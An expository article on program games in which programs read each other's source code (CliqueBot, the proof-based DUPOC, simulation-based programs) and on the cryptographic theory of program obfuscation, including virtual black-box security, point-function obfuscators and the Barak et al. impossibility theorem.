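# Program obfuscation and what an opponent's source code can reveal

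## Games between programs that read each other's source code

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but its text no longer shows how it works. Cryptographers have defined this idea precisely and proved, for some definitions, how much a rewritten program can hide. Game theorists study what happens when each party to a conflict can read the program that will act for the other. They have found that two self-interested parties can then cooperate where they would otherwise have no reason to. Obfuscation is relevant to these games when a player gains by showing her code to an opponent but would rather keep its workings private.

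### A dilemma with one move

The standard example of failed cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same time and only once, whether to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. A player's own payoff is therefore:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
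| **She defects** | 3 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gives a player 3 and cooperating gives her 2. If the other player defects, defecting gives her 0 and cooperating gives her −1. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so she prefers it whatever she expects her opponent to do. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. Both players reason this way and end up with 0, although they could have had 2 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only her own.

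Cooperation can become an equilibrium when the same two players meet for an uncertain number of rounds, because each can punish a defection by defecting later. The best-known strategy for the repeated game, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Players can't retaliate in a single-round game, so something else has to make one player's move depend on the other's.

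### Submitting a program instead of a move

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move in an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs as input and outputs its player's move. If two players submit programs *p* and *q*, the first player's move is *p*(*q*), the output of *p* on the text of *q*, and the second player's move is *q*(*p*). The payoffs are those of the ordinary game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other players' programs stay the same.

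Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace this construction to McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998, before Tennenholtz gave the equilibrium its present name. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits the idea to K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their programs written on their foreheads as numbers. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had Internet commerce in mind. In one of his examples, two users of a shared computer each use a program to decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping her own closed while the other's is open.

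The construction assumes that the source code a player shows is the program that chooses her move, and that every program halts. In Tennenholtz's version, one computer runs all the submitted programs, so nobody can show one program and run another. He also restricts the players to a programming language without loops, so every program halts. Cooper and colleagues allow a richer language, leave the payoffs undefined when programs run forever, and compare a player's program only with alternatives that halt.

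### The program that cooperates only with its copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard called it MIRROR. It is now usually called CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within the clique of its own copies.

Two copies of CliqueBot are in equilibrium. When both players submit it, each program finds that the two texts match and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The best available payoff against a defector is 0, so neither player has a reason to switch. Defection still dominates cooperation as a move, but a player in the program game cannot change her move without changing her program, and the opponent's program reacts to that change.

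It is less obvious that a program can recognise its own text. It cannot carry a complete copy of itself for comparison, since that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard's solution is to store half of the program and use it twice. The first half consists of instructions, and the second half is the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's first half matches the quoted passage, and that the rest of the opponent's program is that passage in quotation marks. Howard printed a working 37-line version in BASIC. Many later treatments skip the trick and assume that each program has access to its own source code.

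Howard also imagined a tournament with five copies of CliqueBot and five programs that always defect, in which everyone plays everyone else once. With the payoffs used here, each defector fails to exploit CliqueBot and gets 0 from each of its nine games. Each copy of CliqueBot gets 2 from each of the other four copies and 0 from each defector, for a total of 8. Howard used slightly different payoffs, which gave each defector 9 and each copy of CliqueBot 13.

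Two programs that defect regardless of their input are also a program equilibrium, because a player whose opponent always defects can get a payoff of at most 0. Letting programs read each other's source code therefore adds better equilibria to the game but does not remove mutual defection.

A more practical weakness is that CliqueBot needs an exact match. Howard saw that adding a space to one line creates a new type, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has written much of the recent work on the subject, gave another example in an interview with Filan on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules are equivalent, but the programs defect against each other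 because their texts differ. Players can agree on one text if they talk beforehand, but those who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, will hardly ever write the same one.

### Which outcomes openness can sustain

Text comparison is fragile, but it is enough to establish which outcomes program equilibria can reach. Tennenholtz proved that a list of payoffs, one for each player, arises in some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and individually rational. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a family of results about repeated games. Payoffs are feasible if the players can obtain them on average by some choice of strategies, where each player may randomise independently of the others. They are individually rational if each player gets at least her minimax payoff, which is the most she can secure when all the others play to keep her payoff as low as possible.

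The proof extends CliqueBot to any game with any number of players. All players submit the same program, which lists the strategy each player has agreed to play and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the others use to punish her. The program first checks which player it is acting for, then compares everyone else's text with its own. If player 3's text differs, it plays its part in punishing player 3. If all the texts match, it plays the agreed strategy. A lone deviator gets at most her minimax payoff, which by assumption is no more than she gets under the agreement. In repeated games, players punish a deviation in later rounds, but these programs can punish it in a single round because they detect it in the text before anyone has moved.

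In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 0, since an opponent can always defect and the best reply to that earns 0. Players can therefore sustain any feasible pair of payoffs in which neither gets less than 0, including some lopsided ones. Oesterheld mentioned to Filan an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 0.8 and the second 2.4. The second player's rate of cooperation could drop as low as one third, where the first player averages 0, the same as under mutual defection. Below that, the first player would do better to submit a program that always defects. The theorem identifies the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium, but it doesn't help them choose among the equilibria.

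### Comparing, proving, running

A submitted program can use its opponent's code in three ways. It can compare the code with some other text, as CliqueBot does, search for a proof about what the opponent will do, or run the opponent's program and look at the result. Programs that use an opponent's code only by running it are called simulation-based. Proof-based and simulation-based programs were developed as less fragile alternatives to exact matching.

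*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a proof-based program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DUPOC checks whether any string of characters up to some length *k* is a valid formal proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Bárász and colleagues studied programs of this kind in 2014, in an idealised setting without limits on time and memory.

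Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough. This is surprising because a proof that the opponent cooperates seems to require a proof that the opponent finds a proof that the first program cooperates. That would require a proof about the first program's own search, and so on forever. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what would happen, and about 95% expected the search to run out, in which case both programs would defect.

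The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It applies to formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true" for some statement C, then it can prove C itself. Such a system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true, but the theorem's condition holds for two copies of DUPOC when C is the statement that both cooperate. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and because the programs are identical, a proof about one is a proof about the other. Anyone who reads the code can therefore verify that a proof of C, if short enough to find, would make C true. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, C then has a proof that the programs can find, so both cooperate.

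The proof of the theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if there is a proof of this sentence, then both programs cooperate." Suppose Ψ has a proof. The formal system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and the programs cooperate when they find such a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is Ψ itself. This argument establishes Ψ without assuming it, and writing it out formally gives a proof of Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

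Two copies of DUPOC also form a program equilibrium. A player can get 3 only by defecting against a program that cooperates, and DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate too. As long as the formal system proves nothing false, DUPOC never gets −1. An extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference, because the proof is about what the program does. Critch and colleagues also examine a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, although it seems friendlier than DUPOC. The argument is the same as for two copies of DUPOC, with cooperation and defection swapped.

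Searching for a proof by checking every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, although Critch and colleagues expect that a well-directed search could be far quicker. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues raise the same difficulty about large neural networks, because it may be impossible to prove anything about their outputs.

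A program can run its opponent instead of proving things about it. But if two programs each run the other on their own source code and copy the resulting move, neither ever finishes, as Howard noticed. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each run starts another until one cooperates outright, and every earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation. With ε at 1%, the chain is about 100 programs long on average.

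### Access to a program and limits on the reader

CliqueBot needs the opponent's exact text, DUPOC needs a text that it can reason about, and Oesterheld's program needs only the opponent's output on a given input. Cryptographers describe this difference with the terms black-box and white-box access. Someone with black-box access to a program (also called oracle access) can only run it on inputs she chooses and see the outputs. Someone with white-box access has the program's text, so she can run it too. How much more white-box access gives her depends on what she can work out from the text. The definitions have to account for computing time, because a reader with unlimited time could try a program on every possible input or take apart the most tangled code.

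Much of the theory concerns circuits. A circuit is a program in the form of a fixed network of logic gates, each of which combines one or two bits into a new bit. Its size is the number of gates. Its inputs have a fixed length, it has no loops, and it always finishes. A program with loops can be turned into a circuit once the input length and a limit on the running time are fixed, so circuits are less restrictive than they might seem. But in program games, where the input is an opponent's source code, a circuit can read only code up to a certain length.

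Cryptographers call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*⁵, where *n* measures the size of the problem. In cryptography *n* is often the length of a secret key, which the designer can increase to gain security. At *n* = 128, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs 16,384 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁸, which no computer will ever carry out. Polynomial time is a crude standard, since *n*¹⁰⁰ steps are also hopeless in practice, but definitions based on it do not depend on the make of the computer.

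Cryptographers also have to tolerate some chance of failure, because an attacker can always guess a key by luck. They call a probability negligible if it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every other fraction of this form as *n* grows. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not. An attacker who succeeds with probability 1/*n*¹⁰ will probably succeed at least once in *n*¹⁰ attempts, and that many attempts still counts as efficient. If the probability is negligible, no efficient number of attempts makes success likely.

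A one-way function is a function that an efficient algorithm can compute but no efficient algorithm can invert. Given the output for a random input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers. Computers can do this quickly, but nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, a famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers assume that they exist because most of cryptography needs them.

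A program might print "open" when its input is one particular secret string of *n* random bits, and "closed" on every other input. Someone with black-box access and *q* attempts finds the secret with probability at most *q*/2ⁿ, which is negligible for any efficient number of attempts. Someone with white-box access can simply read the secret if the programmer wrote it into the code. The programmer could instead apply a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, store only the result, and have the program apply the same function to whatever the user types and compare. The program behaves exactly as before, but an efficient reader can no longer recover the secret from its code. The code still contains the stored result, which nobody could have learned by trying inputs.

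People have reasons to want this kind of protection for programs much more complicated than a lock. A buyer's bargaining program, for example, might contain the highest price she is willing to pay. When Filan asked why mutual transparency is so rare in automated trading, Oesterheld answered that one firm's gain there is usually another's loss, and that firms do not want competitors to know how their programs work. But CliqueBot and DUPOC use the text of the opponent's program to decide whether to cooperate, so a player who hides too much of her code may make cooperation impossible. Could a player hand over working code that reveals only its behaviour, and would sharing it still be useful?

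## What it would mean for code to reveal only its behaviour

Cryptographers treat code as revealing only its behaviour if someone who reads the obfuscated program can work out nothing that someone with only black-box access to it could not. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) turns this comparison into a definition, first presented in 2001, called the virtual black-box (VBB) property.

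### The VBB definition

An obfuscator O is a randomised algorithm that turns a circuit C into another circuit O(C). Barak and colleagues require O(C) to give the same output as C on every input.

They also allow O(C) to be larger than C by at most a polynomial factor, and for programs with loops the same limit applies to the running time. Without this limit, an obfuscator could output a table of the program's results on every possible input. The table would reveal only the program's behaviour, but its size would grow exponentially with the length of the input.

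The remaining condition is about secrecy. For every efficient reader A there has to be an efficient simulator S, an algorithm that never sees the text and still does about as well as A. For every circuit C,

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

Here A(O(C)) is the single bit that the reader outputs after studying the obfuscated text. S^C is the simulator with black-box access to C, and its only other input is |C|, the size of the circuit. The function α is negligible. The reader's bit can be her answer to any yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether the first digit of a hidden password is odd. The condition is equivalent to requiring that her chance of answering any such question correctly exceed the simulator's by at most a negligible amount.

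The simulator can be designed for a particular reader, but that same simulator must work for every circuit. The guarantee therefore covers carelessly chosen passwords as well as random ones. It means only that someone reading the code does no better than someone who keeps trying passwords, so a four-digit PIN can still be found in at most 10,000 attempts.

VBB obfuscation does not hide a program's size, because the simulator receives it. A programmer can hide the size by first adding idle gates, so that every program she might have written is equally large. For programs with loops, VBB obfuscation does not hide the running time either. Barak and colleagues let the simulator set a time limit for each run and see whether the program finishes, since anyone with the text can time it. VBB obfuscation therefore would not hide that a bargaining program takes longer over one customer's offers.

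### Why the reader outputs one bit

*Lecture 19* (Block, 2026), from a university course on cryptography, introduces VBB as the strongest possible definition of security, but Barak and colleagues chose the weakest of four versions. In the most demanding version, the reader may output anything, and the simulator must produce something that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from it. That version fails trivially if the program is hard to reconstruct from its outputs. The reader can print the text she received, which is a working copy of the program, but a simulator with only black-box access cannot produce one.

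Wee (2005) showed in *On Obfuscating Point Functions* that the functions an obfuscator can protect against readers with longer outputs are exactly those that an efficient algorithm can reconstruct from queries, so obfuscating them protects nothing.

A reader who can output only one bit can't win by copying the program's text, but she can still reveal a secret. If she could extract a password from the text, she could output its first bit, which the simulator would fail to match. Barak and colleagues also chose this weak version because they wanted to prove that no obfuscator achieves VBB for every program, and if a weak requirement can't be met, neither can stronger ones. They concede that the one-bit version is too weak for many of the uses people had hoped for.

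### A price that seven questions reveal

Suppose a seller writes a program that accepts any whole-number offer of at least a secret price, which lies between 0 and 100. She obfuscates it perfectly and gives it to a buyer. If the price is 62, the buyer can proceed as follows:

| Offer | Answer | Price must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | no | 51 and 100 |
| 75 | yes | 51 and 75 |
| 63 | yes | 51 and 63 |
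| 57 | no | 58 and 63 |
| 60 | no | 61 and 63 |
| 62 | yes | 61 and 62 |
| 61 | no | 62 and 62 |

Each answer roughly halves the range. Seven answers always suffice, because they can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 cases and there are only 101 possible prices. Adding more possible prices hardly helps the seller. If she sets the price in cents, there are 10,001 possibilities, and the buyer needs 14 questions.

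A seller who bargains in person can walk away after three low offers, but a buyer who holds the seller's program can restart it as often as she likes to find the lowest price it will accept. Rewriting the code cannot hide that price as long as the program still answers every offer in the same way.

The program nevertheless easily meets the VBB definition. An obfuscator can find the price by binary search and publish the instruction "accept any offer of at least 62". A simulator can find the price in the same way and give the same instruction to the reader's algorithm, which then behaves exactly as it would with the real text. Barak and colleagues make this point about every class of functions that is learnable from queries, meaning that an efficient algorithm with black-box access can write a program that computes the function. Weighted sums are another example, because anyone can find each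 weight by setting its input to 1 and the others to 0.

In *Towards a Theory of Special-purpose Program Obfuscation*, Asghar, Galbraith and colleagues (2020) find this verdict unhelpful for software developers, who usually have one particular secret to protect. Their own definition requires an obfuscator to keep that secret from anyone reading the code, so a threshold program like the seller's counts as impossible to obfuscate. This definition is more useful for a player in a program game, because she has to ask what an opponent could learn by running her code before she asks how well an obfuscator hides it.

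### Password checkers

A program that accepts one secret string and rejects all others, like the lock in the previous section, is the opposite case. It computes what cryptographers call a point function. Black-box access is useless when the secret is random, so the function is not learnable. An obfuscator therefore has a secret to protect, and cryptographers have built obfuscators that protect it.

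Storing a one-way function of the secret, as that lock does, doesn't guarantee that the code reveals only its behaviour. Suppose the function is a one-way permutation π, which maps the *n*-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. A reader of the code can report the first bit of the stored value π(*x*), while a simulator that never tries *x* can only guess it. One-way functions are also guaranteed to be hard to invert only on random inputs, and people don't choose passwords at random.

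Wee's obfuscator repairs both faults. To hide an *n*-bit password *x*, it works like this:

1. Choose 3*n* random strings of *n* bits each, to serve as masks.
2. Compute the sequence *x*, π(*x*), π(π(*x*)) and so on, until it has 3*n* entries.
3. Reduce each entry to one bit with the help of its own mask: look only at the positions where the mask has a 1, and record whether the entry has an odd or even number of 1s there. The entry 1011 with the mask 0110 gives 0 + 1, which is odd, so the bit is 1.
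4. Publish the masks, the 3*n* recorded bits, and a program that repeats the computation on whatever the user types and accepts if all 3*n* bits match.

For *n* = 128 the published data take up about 6 kilobytes. The sequence computed from a wrong password differs from the one computed from *x* at every stage, because π never maps two different strings to the same string. So a wrong password gives the matching bit at each stage with probability exactly ½, and passes the whole test with probability 1/2³ⁿ. Even summed over every possible pair of passwords, the chance that the masks allow any wrong one to pass is at most 1/2ⁿ. Wee therefore allows the obfuscator to fail with negligible probability.

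Secrecy depends on the strong assumption that no efficient attacker can invert π on more than polynomially many of its 2ⁿ inputs. The usual definition of a one-way function would let an attacker succeed on 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ inputs, since that is a tiny fraction. But 2⁶⁴ is about 18 billion billion, enough to include every password anyone has ever used. Wee admits having no strong intuition about whether such a permutation exists. There is some evidence that one does. A truly random permutation has the property if everyone can only query it, and no known method for the related problem of finding an input that satisfies a circuit does much better than trying every input.

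Under this assumption, the published bits look like random noise to any given reader, except for a short list of passwords. If the list were long, the reader could predict some of the bits for many passwords, and a known decoding method would turn those predictions into inversions of π on more inputs than the assumption allows. The simulator carries the list and tries each entry on the black box. If the box accepts one, the simulator obfuscates that password afresh and runs the reader on the result. If it accepts none, the simulator runs the reader on random noise. The reader therefore gains nothing over an attacker who tries the listed passwords on the black box.

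Wee's simulator falls short of the definition in one respect, because it has to grow to match the reader more closely. Ran Canetti had obfuscated point functions in 1997 under a different assumption, which Wee restates. It is a strong form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which holds that someone who sees *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ cannot tell *g*ᵃᵇ from a random power of *g*. Canetti needs this to be true even when *a* is merely hard to guess rather than uniformly random. In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, Canetti and Dakdouk hide programs that release a stored message when they receive the right password. This amounts to encryption that stays safe with a weak key, in that an attacker can do little but try every key.

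### Comparing the result of a computation

A password checker compares its input directly with a secret, while a compute-and-compare program first applies a function *f* to the input and then checks whether the result equals a secret target *y*. For example, *f* might decrypt a message with a secret key, so that users can check whether an encrypted message contains a particular text without having the key. *Lockable Obfuscation* (Goyal, Koppula and Waters, 2017) and *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) independently presented obfuscators for these programs.

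Both rely on the learning-with-errors (LWE) assumption, which is far better studied than Wee's. Linear equations are easy to solve, but the assumption is that adding a small random error to each one, with all arithmetic done modulo a large number, makes them infeasible to solve and makes the results look like random numbers.

Wichs and Zirdelis first treat functions *f* that a program can compute in simple steps, each reading one input bit. For each step, the obfuscator publishes one matrix for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1, and the user multiplies the matrices that match her input. For each output bit of *f*, the product is approximately one of two final matrices, depending on whether the output bit is 0 or 1, times the same secret factor. The obfuscator chooses the final matrices so that the ones for the bits of *y* add up to zero. When the user adds her products, the sum is therefore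 close to zero if *f* of her input equals *y*. A reader who cannot guess *y* does not know which matrices cancel, and everything she sees looks random.

For an arbitrary *f*, the obfuscator publishes an encryption of *f*, using a scheme that allows computation on encrypted data. The user computes the encrypted value of *f* on her input, and the obfuscated part only has to test whether that value decrypts to *y*.

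The guarantee covers programs in which *y* remains hard to guess for someone who knows *f*. It holds on average over such programs, whereas VBB proper holds for every one. A reader who cannot guess *y* also can't find an input that the program accepts, so for her it might as well always answer no. Wichs and Zirdelis acknowledge that this looks odd, since nobody needs a program that always answers no. But the program works correctly for people who know more about *y* than the reader does, and it is useful to them.

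### Readers who already know something

The VBB definition assumes a reader who starts with only the obfuscated program. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argue that real readers nearly always have side information, or auxiliary input. In their example, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel, and a month later another that decrypts only those about recruiting. Both contain the same secret key. The VBB definition protects each program by itself but does not guarantee security against someone who holds both.

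Goldwasser and Kalai therefore give the reader and the simulator the same extra string *z*, and the simulator has to match the reader whatever *z* is. They distinguish side information that may depend on the hidden program, like Bob's first program, from side information fixed before the program was chosen at random. If Bob also worked for Carol, who has her own key, her programs would be of the second kind.

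The stronger requirement fails for many ordinary cryptographic programs, including encryption algorithms and functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In the argument, the side information is a locked box that holds a secret bit and opens for any short program that agrees with the hidden one on a fixed list of inputs. A reader with the obfuscated program already has such a program, so she can open the box and read the bit. A simulator can look up the outputs on the list, but it cannot compress them into a short program because they look random.

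The box itself needs protection, or the simulator could read the bit from it. For side information that depends on the program, Goldwasser and Kalai could therefore prove only that either nobody can obfuscate boxes of this kind or nobody can obfuscate the cryptographic programs. They also proved, without any unproven assumption, that side information fixed in advance defeats obfuscation of certain programs that compute a secret function only for users who present the solution to a puzzle. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, built the box from witness encryption, which encrypts a message so that anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can read it. If witness encryption exists, nobody can obfuscate the cryptographic programs when side information depends on the program. Using indistinguishability obfuscation,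 a weaker kind of obfuscation, they extended this result to side information fixed in advance.

Nobody is likely to come across such a box by accident, but a definition that allows every *z* has to allow this one. Bitansky and colleagues also point out that an obfuscated program inside a larger protocol is sent alongside other messages that depend on the same secrets. This happens, for example, when a firm sends each of its trading partners a program containing the same key.

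Obfuscated password checkers are more resistant to side information. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any obfuscator for point functions remains secure against side information fixed in advance. They say that Canetti's also withstands side information about the password itself, under his assumption, but doubt that Wee's does. The compute-and-compare obfuscators remain secure as long as someone with the side information would still find the target hard to guess. If a reader of the code knows that the password is one of ten words, she can find it in at most ten attempts, but so can a simulator given the same ten words.

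## Why no method can hide every program

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator has the VBB property for every program. They built programs that reveal almost nothing to someone with black-box access, but whose secrets anyone with the text can work out, however thoroughly an obfuscator has rewritten it. The proof relies on the fact that only someone with a program's text can give that text to another program as input.

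### Two programs that share a secret

Let *a* and *b* be random strings of *k* bits each. Program C returns *b* if its input is *a*, and returns *k* zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a reader has obfuscated copies of both programs, O(C) and O(D). She may be unable to find *a* or *b* in either text, but she can run O(D) on the text of O(C). O(D) behaves like D, so it runs O(C) on *a*. O(C) behaves like C, so it returns *b*, and O(D) outputs 1. The attack works against every obfuscator because it only requires that obfuscated programs behave like the originals.

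If we replace C with a program Z that returns *k* zeros on every input, the reader does the same thing and gets 0, unless *b* is all zeros.

A simulator can also run C and D, but it has no text of C to give to D, so it can only try programs it writes itself. If the secrets are 128 bits long, each input it tries on C equals *a* with probability 1/2¹²⁸. Each program it gives to D returns *b* on input *a* with the same probability, because *b* is random. After 2⁶⁰ attempts, about a billion billion, the chance that the simulator has received anything but zeros is at most 2⁶⁰/2¹²⁸ = 1/2⁶⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10²⁰. As long as it receives only zeros, it gets the same answers from C as from Z.

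| Probability of outputting 1 | Given C and D | Given Z and D |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with both obfuscated texts | 1 | 1/2¹²⁸ |
| Simulator with 2⁶⁰ attempts | some probability *p* | within 1/2⁶⁸ of *p* |

The VBB property requires the simulator to come close to the reader in both columns, so *p* would have to be close to both 1 and 0, which is impossible. A simulator that always outputs 1 is wrong about Z, and one that tosses a coin is off by a half in both cases.

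If programs can contain loops, some never finish, so D stops running a program after a fixed number of steps and returns 0. Under the definition, an obfuscator can slow a program down by at most a polynomial factor, so the designer of D can set the limit high enough for any permitted version of C to finish.

### Merging the two programs

The VBB definition applies to a single program, but C and D are two. Barak and colleagues therefore combine them into one program F that takes an extra input bit. If the bit is 0, F runs C on the rest of the input, and if it is 1, F runs D. Black-box access to F is equivalent to black-box access to both C and D.

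A reader who holds O(F) can turn it into two programs by fixing the extra bit at 0 in one copy and at 1 in the other. She runs the second copy on the text of the first and gets 1. If the obfuscator started from a merger of Z and D instead, she gets 0. A simulator again cannot tell the two mergers apart except by guessing a random string, so no obfuscator has the VBB property for all programs with loops. Because the simulator can only guess, this part of the proof does not assume that any problem is hard to compute.

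### Circuits that are too large to read

The proof is harder for circuits because their inputs have a fixed length. While C and D are separate circuits, the designer can give D an input long enough for any obfuscated version of C. Once they are merged into a single circuit F, D's input must hold O(F), the obfuscated version of the whole circuit, including D. Lengthening that input makes F larger, which makes O(F) larger, so the input is never long enough.

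Barak and colleagues get round this by changing D so that nobody has to put C's text into it. The reader evaluates C herself, one gate at a time, on encrypted bits. The new D contains an encryption key and does three jobs:

1. Given a number *i*, it returns an encryption of the *i*-th bit of *a*.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and returns an encryption of the result.
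3. Given *k* encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns *a* if they spell *b*. Otherwise it returns zeros.

To encrypt a bit, D picks a string *r*, applies to it a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and flips the bit if the function gives 1. The encrypted bit consists of *r* and the resulting bit. D has to give the same output whenever it gets the same input, so it derives *r* from its input with a second keyed function instead of choosing it at random.

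A reader with O(F) first asks for the 128 encrypted bits of *a*. She then goes through the gates of her copy of C in order. If a gate takes the AND of the first two bits of *a*, for example, she gives D their encryptions and the word AND, and D returns an encryption of the result, which she can use at later gates. After the last gate she has encryptions of the bits of C(*a*), which is *b*. She gives these to D, which returns *a*. She then runs her copy of C on *a* and outputs 1 if the result is not all zeros. If she has Z instead of C, she always outputs 0.

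If the copy has a million gates, this takes about a million runs of D. With a 128-bit *r*, an encrypted bit is 129 bits long, so the reader's longest request is 128 × 129 = 16,512 bits, plus a few to specify the job. This removes the obstacle, because the request length does not grow with the size of the obfuscated circuit.

A simulator can make the same requests, but it doesn't have C's gates. It can run C only on plain strings, and it has *a* only in encrypted form. It can evaluate its own circuits on the encrypted *a*, but then D's third job gives it information only if the result happens to be *b*. Barak and colleagues prove that D's second job doesn't help the simulator break the encryption. Although D decrypts whatever it receives, it encrypts every answer. If the simulator can't tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, it also can't tell D's real answers to these requests from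 encryptions of 0.

In 2001 nobody knew whether any encryption scheme could let people compute on encrypted bits without the key, so D has to contain a key and do the computing itself.

*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the impossibility theorem, under a cryptographic assumption, to obfuscators that turn an ordinary circuit into a quantum state. Its counterexample needs only ordinary circuits. An earlier attempt by Alagic and Fefferman to carry over the gate-by-gate proof needed quantum circuits in the counterexample, because running the obfuscated state is a quantum operation.

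### Why the theorem needs no assumption

The circuit proof uses encryption that exists only if one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Barak and colleagues remove this condition for efficient obfuscators, the only practical kind, by showing that any efficient obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function.

A VBB obfuscator can be used to build a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose a circuit outputs a secret bit *m* on one secret input and 0 everywhere else. The function maps the secret input, *m* and the obfuscator's random choices to the obfuscated circuit. It is easy to compute because the obfuscator is efficient. Anyone who could invert it would learn *m*. But a simulator with black-box access to the circuit can hardly do better than guess *m*, since it would have to find the secret input first. Under the VBB property, an efficient reader can do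 no better than the simulator, so no efficient reader can invert the function.

If one-way functions exist, the proof with encrypted bits rules out obfuscators for all circuits. If they don't exist, there can be no efficient obfuscator, because it could be used to build a one-way function. Either way, no efficient obfuscator works for all circuits. The assumption that one-way functions exist still matters for obfuscators with unlimited running time, because the proof doesn't rule them out without it.

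### Code that any working copy gives away

The programs described so far leak one bit. Barak and colleagues add a third part to F that, on input *a*, returns the complete text of D and another random string, *c*. A reader with any circuit that behaves like F can find *a* and then reconstruct F's original source code exactly, in time roughly quadratic in that circuit's running time. Someone with only black-box access cannot tell *c* from a fresh random string. Barak and colleagues call programs of this kind unobfuscatable.

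If one-way functions exist, the obfuscator still fails even if it has unlimited time, needs to work for only a small but non-negligible fraction of these programs, and has to hide only one bit, chosen in advance, from one known reader.

Unobfuscatable programs also defeat some of the uses cryptographers had in mind for obfuscation. When Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key encryption in 1976, they suggested making it out of ordinary encryption by writing a program that encrypts with a secret key, scrambling it until nobody can work backwards from it, and publishing the result. Barak and colleagues show that this can't work in general by constructing encryption schemes that are secure in the usual sense, but whose key can be extracted by anyone who has a working encryption program.

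Their signature scheme works the same way. Each signature consists of an ordinary signature, the value of an unobfuscatable program on the message, and the signing key combined bit by bit with that program's hidden string *c*. People who only see signatures can't separate the key from *c*. But any program that signs messages contains a working copy of the unobfuscatable program, so someone who holds the signing program can reconstruct the unobfuscatable one, find *c* and recover the key. A scheme that is secure against people who only see signatures may therefore be insecure against people who hold the program, though this doesn't show that every signing program reveals its key.

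### Approximate copies and simple circuits

An obfuscator might escape the theorem by producing a program that is occasionally wrong. Barak and colleagues allow for this by requiring that, on every input, the obfuscated program be right with probability at least 1 − ε over the obfuscator's random choices. Requiring it to be right only on most inputs would not be enough. A program that checks digital signatures rejects nearly every random input, because valid signatures are extremely rare, so a useless program that rejects everything would agree with it on almost all inputs.

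The reader's method can fail against such a program. The requests she makes to D depend on how her copy of C is built. An obfuscator could pick one of a vast number of ways to build C, work out which requests it leads to, and make D answer only those requests incorrectly. D's answer to any given request would very rarely be wrong, but the reader would always get at least one wrong answer.

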